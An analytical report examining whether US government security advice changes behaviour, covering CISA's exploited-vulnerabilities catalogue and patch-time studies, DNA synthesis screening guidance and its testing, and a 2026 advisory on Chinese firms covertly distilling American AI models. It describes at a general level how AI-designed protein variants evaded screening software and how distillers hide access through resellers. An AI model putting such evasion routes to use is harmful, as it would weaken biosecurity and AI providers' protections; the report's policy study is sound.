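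## The US catalogue of exploited software flaws

The Equifax case concerns one company and one alert. Since November 2021, CISA has published hundreds of similar warnings in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of software flaws that attackers have already used. Researchers can scan the internet to see how long organisations leave these flaws open, so they have far more data on responses to the catalogue than to the aviation or grid warnings. But the data are easy to misread because organisations already have other reasons to fix the flaws CISA lists.

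### How CISA chooses what to list

Software companies and researchers report more flaws than any organisation can fix promptly. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a 2023 CISA blog post by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, reports that over 25,000 were disclosed in 2022 alone. In explaining *BOD 22-01*, the CISA order that created the catalogue, officials estimated that attackers had exploited fewer than 4 percent of all known flaws, but had begun using half of those within two days of disclosure. A firm that knows which flaws attackers are using can fix those first.

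CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets out three criteria for adding a flaw to the catalogue. First, the flaw must have an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each publicly known flaw a unique number. Second, there must be reliable evidence that someone has tried to exploit it without the system owner's permission. A failed attempt counts, even one against a honeypot (a decoy computer that researchers set up to attract attackers), but scanning for the flaw or demonstrating an attack in a laboratory does not. Third, the flaw must have a clear remedy, usually an update from the software's maker.

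These entries are much more specific than the FAA's circulars or the Aurora advisory, and easier to pass on within a company. Several security firms have built the catalogue into their scanning products, so a company's software can flag a listed flaw without any employee reading CISA's website. This would have helped with Equifax's outdated mailing list, but not with its badly configured scanner.

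### An order to agencies and advice to everyone else

The 2021 directive legally required federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline. The default deadline was two weeks, or six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not install a fix had to take the affected system off its network. Agencies also had to report their progress regularly. But CISA did not penalise agencies that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

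The deadlines were only advice for private firms, as with other binding operational directives. CISA "strongly recommends" that all organisations prioritise listed flaws, and firms see the entries and deadlines on the same day as agencies.

CISA replaced the directive on 10 June 2026. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the catalogue continues, but an agency's deadline now depends on four factors:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet;
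- whether the flaw is in the catalogue;
- whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack;
- whether a successful attacker would gain total or only partial control.

If all four answers are the most dangerous ones, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether attackers have got in, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Federal deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). CISA shortened them partly because AI may help attackers strike sooner after an update is released. But agencies can leave many lesser flaws until a system's next major upgrade. At one agency that CISA analysed, about 1 percent of flaws would need fixing within three days and more than 60 percent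 could wait.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Federal News Network that he was "dubious" more than a hundred agencies could work that fast.

The new directive is still only advice to most private firms, and CISA (2026) offered it to them as a set of "practical tools". But it reaches some firms indirectly. Agencies must review their contracts and decide whether contractors should follow the same rules, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, will require suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. Researchers comparing agencies with firms that received only advice will have to exclude these suppliers.

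### What Bitsight measured

The most widely reported study of the catalogue's effect is *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), from Bitsight. Bitsight sells ratings that customers use to judge their own security and that of their suppliers, so it benefits when people worry about unfixed flaws. But it scans the entire internet from outside, so its data also cover organisations that never bought its products. Edwards used these scans to follow 1.4 million organisations through 2023. About 35 percent had at least one listed flaw on an internet-facing system that year.

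Bitsight can detect only flaws that are visible from the internet without breaking in. It looked for 7,772 flaws, including 195 from the catalogue, or about a fifth of the catalogue's entries. Flaws in software on employees' laptops, for example, are almost entirely missing from its data.

Edwards analysed the scans using survival curves, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients take to recover or die. Here, a flaw "survives" until the organisation fixes it. The method is useful because many flaws are still open when the observation ends, and leaving them out would make organisations look faster than they are. The usual estimate of the share of flaws still open at time *t*, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, is

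S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … 

with one term for each time up to *t* at which somebody fixes a flaw. In each term, *n* is the number of flaws still open and under observation just before that time, and *d* is the number fixed at that time.

Suppose researchers start with 100 open flaws, and organisations fix 10 in the first month. The researchers then lose track of 30 others. In the second month, organisations fix 12 of the remaining 60. The estimated share still open is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. Counting the 30 lost flaws as unfixed would give 78 percent, but organisations may have fixed some of them.

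The median time to fix a flaw is the point at which the curve reaches 50 percent. Edwards found a median of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for the others.

Edwards asked whether organisations fix listed flaws faster, and they clearly do. The two medians alone cannot show that the catalogue is the reason, but others concluded that it was. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* said the catalogue was having a "tangibly positive effect", and the headline of Bitsight's *The truth about KEV* called CISA's deadlines a "good influence" on private firms.

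### Why organisations would fix listed flaws faster anyway

Listed flaws tend to be more severe than unlisted ones. Security teams commonly use a scoring system that rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical, and many fix critical flaws first. In Bitsight's sample, nearly 60 percent of listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 percent of the rest. The gap in fix times changes considerably when Edwards compares flaws of the same severity. The times below for each severity level come from The Register's coverage of the study.

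| Severity | Time to fix a listed flaw | How many times faster than for an unlisted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 137 days | 2.6 |
| High | 238 days | 1.8 |
| Medium | Nearly 18 months | About 1 |
| All levels together | 174 days | About 3.5 |

The gap at each of the three levels is smaller than the headline gap. Part of the headline gap therefore exists only because the listed group has twice the share of critical flaws, which organisations tend to fix sooner whether or not CISA lists them.

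The result for medium-severity flaws fits least well with the view that the catalogue changes what firms do. A company already knows that a critical flaw is urgent, but it has little reason to hurry with a medium one until it learns that attackers are using it. CISA created the catalogue partly to correct this, since attackers often combine several lesser flaws to get into a network. If firms were following the catalogue, we might expect the largest gap among medium-severity flaws, where a listing adds the most information. Instead, firms seem to have followed the severity scores. However, only about 80 of the listed flaws in the sample were not critical, so this result may rest on few medium-severity ones.

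Severity scores also miss some of the reasons organisations hurry to fix flaws. CISA lists a flaw because attackers are using it, and the same attacks lead to news stories, alerts from security companies and calls from worried customers. In October 2026, CISA gave agencies two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a worldwide repair effort that the order made more urgent, so a firm might have fixed PHP that week without ever looking at the catalogue.

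Bitsight's figures on ransomware suggest that such pressures matter. Organisations fixed listed flaws that criminals had used for ransomware about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. CISA had listed both groups, so the listing itself cannot explain the difference. A ransomware label in the catalogue cannot explain much of it either, because CISA began publishing that information only in October 2023 and Edwards studied the whole year. CISA may have warned some organisations directly through a pilot scheme for ransomware warnings that began in March 2023, but most were probably responding to the danger itself or to what they had heard about it elsewhere.

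CISA also selects for flaws that are easy to fix. It lists a flaw only if there is a clear remedy, whereas the unlisted group can include flaws with no update. Listed flaws also tend to be in more widely used products: the typical listed flaw appeared in about one in 1,000 organisations, compared with one in 2,700 for the typical unlisted flaw. Popular products may have better update systems and more people who know how to use them.

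Some features of the study could make the catalogue look less effective than it is. Edwards timed fixes from when Bitsight first detected a flaw, not from when CISA listed it, so an organisation that left a flaw open for a year before the listing and then fixed it within a week would still count as slow. Bitsight also began looking for some flaws late. It could not detect one Microsoft Exchange flaw until September 2023, when it could find only the organisations that had still not fixed it. Edwards checked whether such delays in detection distorted the results on deadlines and found that they mattered much less than a flaw's severity, its deadline or its use in ransomware.

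Some of these biases make the catalogue's effect look larger and others make it look smaller, and nobody has measured their net effect. The catalogue may have made firms fix flaws faster, but the 447-day difference between the two medians is not an estimate of how much faster.

### What the agencies' better record shows

Bitsight also checked how often organisations met CISA's deadlines. They fixed about 40 percent of listed flaws in time, with each flaw weighted by how often Bitsight found it. On average, federal agencies fixed 63 percent more listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. The relative figure is much larger because the other organisations met so few deadlines.

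For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6 percent in time and other organisations fixed 34.2 percent:

53.6 − 34.2 = 19.4 percentage points

19.4 ÷ 34.2 = about 57 percent more

The agencies had an order and the other organisations had only advice, so the 19.4 points are a rough estimate of what compulsion adds. They are not an estimate of what the catalogue does for private firms. To find that, we would need to know what share of these flaws firms would have fixed within the week if CISA had not listed them. Call this share *x*. The effect of the listing on firms is then

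34.2 − x

The listing added 4.2 points if *x* is 30 percent and 24.2 points if *x* is 10 percent. The agencies' 53.6 percent is not part of this calculation, so we would know no more about the effect on firms even if every agency had met every deadline.

Unlike the 2013 Stuxnet survey of electric utilities, this comparison covers the same flaws for both groups and relies on Bitsight's own observations rather than on survey answers.

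But federal agencies differ from other organisations in more than their legal duties. Many are large, and Edwards found that organisations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster, probably because they had better records of their systems and clearer plans for repairing them. The comparison group was also worldwide, so it included companies with no particular reason to follow an American agency's advice. Agencies may also have been ahead before 2021, because an earlier directive had required them to fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems. A fairer test would compare agencies with large American firms and look at how both performed before the catalogue began.

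The order may also have made the advice more useful to private firms. CISA has to keep the catalogue accurate because agencies must act on every entry, and security companies that sell to the government have good reason to build it into their products. A purely advisory list might therefore have influenced private firms less, even though they have no duty to follow this one.

The new directive will offer another chance to measure the effect of making fixes mandatory. From December 2026, agencies will have only three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, while most firms will still have no deadline. If agencies speed up and comparable firms do not, the directive will be the most likely reason. If both speed up equally, they may be responding to faster attacks.

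### Comparing the same flaws before and after listing

Following the same flaw at the same firms before and after CISA lists it would give a better estimate of how listing affects firms. CISA has published some less detailed comparisons of practice over time. Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent at the state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service.

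The 31 percent fall is more relevant here because most of those organisations were under no federal order to fix the flaws. It suggests that organisations can improve without compulsion. But they had volunteered for the service, so they were probably keener on security than most. CISA was also scanning their systems and could tell them which listed flaws they had. A notice that names a firm's own vulnerable server is more useful than a public list, and a trial that sent such notices to randomly chosen firms could measure how much more useful.

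The order in which CISA listed flaws could also explain some of the improvement. It began with large batches of older flaws, many of which organisations had neglected for years. As organisations cleared this backlog, the share of long-exposed flaws would have fallen even if they had responded no faster to new entries. CISA did not report the starting levels or say whether unlisted flaws had followed the same trend.

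The CISA officials also compared listed flaws with unlisted ones and found a far smaller gap than Bitsight, whose medians were 447 days apart. On average, organisations fixed listed flaws nine days faster, or 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The results are not directly comparable, because CISA used means instead of medians and did not say which organisations it had included. The size of the gap evidently depends heavily on whose systems researchers observe and how they measure the delay.

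No published study seems to have tracked private firms' repairs of particular flaws before and after the flaws were listed. Such a study looks feasible, because an update is usually available long before a listing. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compared the date of each flaw's earliest recorded fix with the date of its earliest recorded exploitation, which was usually the date a catalogue listed it. It could order the two dates for 366 flaws, and the fix came first for 307 of them, typically by about six months.

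Researchers could use those months as a baseline. If firms had been fixing 3 percent of the remaining vulnerable systems each week and began fixing 10 percent in the week after CISA listed the flaw, the listing would be a plausible cause. But news of attacks might arrive at the same time, so researchers would also need to look at exploited flaws that CISA had not listed.

Such flaws are hard to find in other official lists. The European Union has a database of exploited flaws, but *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that all but four of its 1,632 entries came from the American catalogue. CISA may have a better comparison group in its own files. When it does not consider a report of exploitation fully reliable, it leaves the flaw out of the catalogue but keeps an internal note. Attackers were probably exploiting some of those flaws. If firms fixed them almost as quickly as similar listed flaws,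 the catalogue itself probably had little effect.

### More listed flaws and slower repairs

In 2025, Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes an annual report on data breaches, studied more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26 percent of listed flaws, down from 38 percent the year before, CyberScoop reported. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

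Verizon's 43 days should not be compared with Bitsight's 174. If organisations fixed only 26 percent of flaws, the 43 days presumably describe only those flaws, whereas Bitsight's survival curves also count flaws still open. The organisations differ too. Some of Verizon's data came from Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing flaws and, according to Abbasi (2026) in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, had contributed more than a billion repair records over four years of the reports. Organisations that use such tools are likely to fix flaws faster than the average organisation on the internet.

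The median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to fix rose from 11 in the earlier period, so the decline from 38 to 26 percent does not show that firms are paying less attention to the catalogue. An organisation that fixed four of 11 flaws one year and four of 16 the next would see its share fall from 36 to 25 percent while doing the same amount of work. Without the catalogue, it might have spent that time fixing flaws that no attacker was using.

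The catalogue may become less useful as it grows. It passed 1,000 entries in 2023 and had more than 1,600 by mid-2026, and a security team with dozens of top priorities still has to decide which to fix first. The 2026 directive gives agencies four questions for ranking the flaws. Private firms can use the same ranking because CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions for every flaw, so a firm only has to work out which of its own systems are exposed to the internet.

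## Government guidance on screening DNA orders

Since 2010 the US government has advised companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check who is ordering and what they are ordering. If a customer used that DNA to start an epidemic, nearly all the victims would be people outside the company, whereas an organisation that fixes a flaw listed in CISA's catalogue mostly protects itself. The DNA companies' response is therefore a better test of whether advice works when the firm would bear little of the harm.

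### The route that US advisers named

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence written in the four letters of the genetic code, and the company builds the matching molecule and ships it. Biologists routinely use this service to develop drugs and vaccines.

In 2002, scientists in New York State reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and DNA that anyone could buy. One of them meant the work as a warning that terrorists could make a biological weapon without first obtaining the virus, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In November 2005 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, set up a group to study the problem, the group's chair reported in *Working Group on Synthetic Genomics* (Relman,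 2006).

The board's December 2006 report assessed the danger that someone could order a dangerous pathogen's genetic material from a commercial supplier. The report was addressed to the government rather than to suppliers. The board wanted common, mandatory screening standards for suppliers, and it wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that complied. In 2007, officials from several agencies began work on a response and chose voluntary guidelines instead, reasoning that these would be easier to update as the science changed and would not need a new regulator.

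Experts disagree about how serious the threat is. Some argue that turning ordered DNA into a working virus is difficult and takes practical skill that nobody can learn from a document. Others reply that the skill is becoming more common and that AI may help people who lack it. A supplier that accepts the first view has less reason to pay for screening, whatever the government recommends.

### Checking customers and sequences

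Screening covers both the customer and the ordered sequence. The supplier verifies the customer's identity and looks for warning signs, such as a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job. It also uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert investigates why the customer wants the sequence, since many legitimate laboratories study dangerous organisms. The supplier then fills or refuses the order. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advises suppliers to contact the FBI if they cannot resolve their concerns.

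The expensive part of screening is the time an expert spends investigating a match. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steeply but that cost has not, so screening makes up a growing share of the cost of filling each order. The customer gains nothing from the check and may have to wait longer. Gammack, the head of a synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening sometimes means turning away revenue, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order.

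HHS published its first guidance in October 2010, telling companies that sell double-stranded DNA, the usual form of a gene, to look for sequences from pathogens and toxins that US law already controlled. It was the first national guidance of its kind in the world, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. In October 2023, HHS extended the guidance to RNA, shorter pieces of DNA, and harmful sequences from organisms that no law controls. HHS also addressed the new version to resellers, research institutions, customers, and manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. ASPR, the HHS office responsible for the guidance, recommends on its page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* that these manufacturers check sequences before the machine makes them.

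### Which came first, the advice or the practice?

Epstein and colleagues give most of the dates needed to answer this.

| Date | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| After the 2001 anthrax letters | | Blue Heron Biotech, an American supplier, agrees to test screening software |
| Summer 2006 | | Blue Heron and six other companies form a consortium to harmonise their security practices |
| December 2006 | The advisory board publishes its report | |
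| June 2007 | Agencies begin work on a response | |
| 3 November 2009 | | An association founded by German suppliers completes a code of conduct |
| 19 November 2009 | | Five large suppliers form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and announce a screening protocol |
| 27 November 2009 | HHS publishes its draft guidance | |
| October 2010 | HHS publishes the final guidance | |
| November 2017 | | IGSC issues the second version of its protocol |
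| October 2023 | HHS revises its guidance | |
| September 2024 | The White House completes a framework linked to research funding | IGSC issues the third version |

Some companies were screening years before the government advised it, and IGSC announced its protocol eight days before HHS published its draft guidance. HHS acknowledged in 2010 that it had developed its guidance in the context of existing industry protocols. Some people in the industry complained that the official standard was lower than the one they already used. The guidance cannot have changed these companies' practice much.

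IGSC has since written that it published the first version of its protocol in response to the 2010 guidance, but it had announced that version almost eleven months before the guidance came out. Gammack, whose company screens its orders, also describes the consortium's protocol as based on federal guidance, although he may have meant a later version. A researcher who interviewed people in the industry today could easily conclude, wrongly, that the guidance led to the protocol.

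The dates do not rule out government influence, however. The founders of the 2006 consortium wanted to prevent misuse, but also to lobby for well-designed regulation before an incident led to worse rules. Congress had already passed a law of the kind they feared. In 2004 it made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox virus punishable by at least 25 years in prison, using a definition so broad that it arguably covered the virus in the smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they might unknowingly help a customer commit this crime. The companies that wrote the 2009 protocols also knew that the advisory board had recommended compulsory standards and that officials were preparing a response, so they may have acted because they expected a rule.

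Suppliers were also under pressure from the press and from each other. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London, which showed suppliers how much bad publicity a single order could bring. In the summer of 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, cheaper form of screening without the human expert. Critics said it would be less effective than what many firms already did, and the two companies withdrew the proposal by September, before HHS had published anything.

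The guidance had a clearer effect on later versions of the protocol. In January 2010 IGSC called the HHS draft largely consistent with its own approach, and promised to test and adopt the details that differed. It wrote that its 2017 version was meant to help ensure compliance with the HHS guidance. IGSC intended the 2024 version to match the guidance HHS had revised eleven months earlier, but by then the White House was also making screening a condition of research funding. The 2024 update is therefore weak evidence of what the revised guidance would have achieved alone.

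### How much of the market screens

A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research organisation, found that compliance with the voluntary guidance was "pervasive", according to Epstein and colleagues. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Neither description gives a percentage, and there seems to be no reliable independent estimate. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*), so it presumably thinks the industry has not yet reached that level.

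Any percentage would also depend on whether it counted sales or suppliers. In a hypothetical market of 100 suppliers, the ten largest make 80 percent of sales and all of them screen. The other 90 share the remaining 20 percent equally, and 30 of them screen. Screening then covers about 87 percent of sales but only 40 percent of suppliers. The share of sales shows how far screening has spread through ordinary commerce, but the share of suppliers matters more for security because a criminal can order from a smaller supplier that does not screen.

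In 2024, two researchers interviewed 18 companies that screen DNA orders and found wide differences in how sensitive the checks were and in whether anyone evaluated them. The guidance was partly responsible. *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes most systems as improvised by individual companies, and attributes some of the uncertainty about what they should detect to ambiguous guidance. Suppliers asked HHS in 2010 for a database of dangerous sequences, but HHS declined because nobody could yet compile one consistently. Ten years later, people who had worked with the guidance told HHS that the lack of an official list had led companies to apply it differently. Electric utilities had made much the same complaint about the Aurora advisory.

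China is a partial comparison because it has no national screening guidance. It has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined IGSC and attested that they screen. Companies can apparently adopt screening without advice from their own government. But these two may have joined to reassure foreign customers, including American ones whose government does recommend screening, so they do not show what would have happened if no government had given advice.

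### The 1918 influenza test

In October 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, tested how well screening worked. With the FBI's approval, the team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that 36 of them shipped DNA. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* he stressed that some of the 36 check orders for hazardous sequences.

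Thirteen of the 38 belonged to IGSC, and 12 of those shipped, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. The results for the other companies follow by subtraction:

| Group | Tested | Shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC members | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Other suppliers | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| All | 38 | 36 | 95% |

One member company and one non-member did not ship, so membership made no visible difference. Only one company in the test detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, so the other company that did not ship must have had a different reason.

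IGSC called the test misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, IGSC replied that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. A supplier would reasonably be less suspicious of a famous university than of a stranger. Esvelt's testimony gave a different account of what the suppliers knew about the customer, and an outsider cannot determine which account is correct without the correspondence.

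If IGSC's second claim is true, members followed the protocol correctly and still shipped the fragments, so the protocol was not enough to stop such orders. FERC had found the same problem with the Aurora advisory. Esvelt did not put all the blame on the suppliers, many of which were screening voluntarily. He helped found SecureDNA, which offers suppliers free screening software, so he has a stake in showing that existing methods are inadequate. That stake does not change how many companies shipped the fragments.

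The test does not measure the effect of the government's guidance. The researchers had designed the orders to be hard to catch, and suppliers might have refused a straightforward request for the same virus because of the 2010 guidance. To estimate that effect, researchers would have needed to send similar orders to the same companies before 2010. The closest thing to an earlier test is the *Guardian* reporter's purchase, which was a single order. The test also cannot show whether the 2023 revision worked, because suppliers had had almost no time to respond to it. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) quotes the MIT team as describing screening practices "employed in October of 2023", the month HHS issued the revision.

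More recent evidence is anecdotal. Campaigners for DNA security recount in IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that a supplier shipped them a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome in 2025 without asking any questions. This doesn't show how many suppliers were still not asking questions.

### A weakness that suppliers learned about in private

Also in October 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI and protein design, Microsoft researchers found that screening software often missed AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. They had generated more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. At the workshop, they showed a draft paper to Greg McKelvey, who led on biosecurity at the White House National Security Council. McKelvey advised them not to distribute it, MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025),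 reported.

*The Paraphrase Project* (Horvitz) describes how the researchers delayed publication and worked privately with four DNA synthesis companies to test and repair the screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the results two years later. By then the team had developed and deployed updates, and in a second round of tests the repaired software flagged all but about 3 percent of the malicious orders. There seems to be no available count of how many suppliers worldwide have installed the updates.

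The companies in the Microsoft project responded much better than the 1918 test suggests suppliers had responded to 13 years of official guidance, but the comparison is uneven. The companies had agreed to take part, and some of their staff became co-authors. They received a precise description of one weakness and helped write the fix, which they could install without investigating more customers or turning away more legitimate business. In its guidance, HHS asked an entire industry to do continuing, costly work and left many of the details open. The size and clarity of the task may explain the difference in results more than who asked or whether they asked in private.

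The government also played only a small part in the Microsoft project. McKelvey influenced when the researchers published, but the companies learned about the weakness from the researchers. The project shows that suppliers will act quickly on a specific warning about their own software even when the potential victims are strangers, but it leaves open whether they would have responded the same way to a published government assessment.

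### Does naming a misuse route help attackers?

Someone who wants to cause harm could learn about a form of misuse from a document that warns suppliers about it. The risk depends on how much the document adds to what is already public. The *New York Times* had reported the poliovirus experiment four years before the advisory board published its 2006 report, so few potential attackers can have learned from the board that they could order DNA. A description of a particular weakness in screening software would be far more useful to them until suppliers repaired it.

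Suppliers want an official list of dangerous sequences because it would make screening cheaper and more consistent. When HHS consulted on its revised guidance in 2022, several respondents warned that publishing such a list could be hazardous. HHS encouraged the industry to develop one, provided that it took measures to prevent misuse. SecureDNA's system, for example, tries to do this by encrypting both the database and the customer's order before comparing them, so that nobody can read the database.

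The Microsoft project used staged disclosure, in which researchers first tell the people who can repair a weakness and publish once the repair is available. Software companies have long handled security flaws this way. Staged disclosure answers much of the objection, because attackers then learn mainly about a weakness that no longer exists, while the companies making the repair get the full details and other scientists can still check the work.

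Staged disclosure works best when a few known organisations can make the repair. Suppliers outside the group may learn of the weakness only when it is published, and those that install updates slowly remain exposed afterwards. The repair may also be incomplete, as it was here. Two years is also a long time to keep a weakness secret, especially if others with the same AI tools could find it independently.

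Secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether advice works. Monrad and colleagues want policies and disclosures to preserve "strategic ambiguity", so that criminals cannot easily tell which suppliers might fill a dangerous order. Publishing each supplier's test results would remove this ambiguity, although it would help honest customers choose a careful supplier and show researchers who had followed the guidance. Testers could instead publish only totals for groups, such as large and small suppliers, and give individual results to the companies and the government. Researchers could then compare the groups over time without identifying the weakest supplier.

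### From advice to conditions on research money

HHS kept its 2010 guidance voluntary even for scientists who received federal grants. The 2015 Venter Institute report suggested requiring these scientists to buy from suppliers that followed the guidance, because they bought a very large share of the double-stranded DNA sold in the United States. This would give suppliers a strong commercial reason to comply. The requirement would directly bind only the researchers, so a supplier could still refuse to screen orders if it was willing to lose those customers.

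In October 2023, President Biden ordered federal agencies to introduce this condition. The White House released a framework on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and completed it that September. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned start dates as 26 April 2025 for the first stage and October 2026 for a stricter one. Suppliers only had to attest that they complied. Biden had told two agencies to develop ways to check compliance, but they had not finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

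On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed an executive order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months. In the meantime it was unclear which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues describe the framework as rescinded, and say the academic researchers they heard from disagreed about whether the 2023 guidance was still in effect. As late as 2 October 2026, Ram told lawyers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the framework's stricter stage would begin on 13 October. A supplier that delayed investing in new screening during these months may have been waiting to learn what the government wanted.

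The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesisers, only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Suppliers will have to check every order of 50 or more genetic letters with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which will also test the suppliers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board recommended a funding condition. The move from advice to rules was also slow for the electricity grid.

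The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers can continue as before. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a law, was still urging Congress in November to combine the bill with a similar House bill and pass the result.

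Many suppliers want to be regulated. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A law would impose on competitors the costs that these manufacturers already bear. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones. The suppliers may still be right that a law is needed, even if they would benefit from it. Their call for one fits the sceptical view of non-binding advice, but they have already paid for screening without a general legal duty to do so, perhaps partly because they fear what a disaster would do to their market.

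The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024 and has no comparable funding condition. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. If all these plans go ahead, the UK will rely on advice, the United States on a funding condition and the EU on a general legal duty.

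Comparing the three will be difficult because suppliers sell across borders. American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so a British supplier may start screening to keep its American customers. Small British suppliers that sell only at home will be the most informative. If they screen as carefully in 2028 as suppliers subject to the American or European rules, advice will look more effective than its critics claim.

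## The 2026 advisory to US AI companies on distillation

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI asked American AI companies to protect their products from copying by competitors. The companies themselves bear most of the loss from copying, unlike the DNA suppliers, whom US officials had asked to spend money protecting other people. The AI companies had therefore begun to defend themselves long before the agencies published anything, so it is hard to tell what the advisory added.

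### What the agencies alleged

Developers routinely use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The NSA, CISA and FBI objected to Chinese companies covertly distilling American models on an industrial scale, in breach of the owners' terms of use. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

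Distillers especially want the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because it can teach another model how to solve a problem as well as what the solution is. One allegation is that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

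Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, as it explained in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), so companies there reach Claude through intermediaries. The agencies described a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They also said that companies use cloud platforms and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

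The agencies wrote that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the companies' conduct, but they stated the conduct itself as fact. In their findings on DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list the models and skills that each company copied but do not explain how they know. Some details also look wrong. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use, so Moonshot would not have needed unauthorised access to it. These errors do not refute the main allegation. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, Anthropic separately accused five of the six companies.

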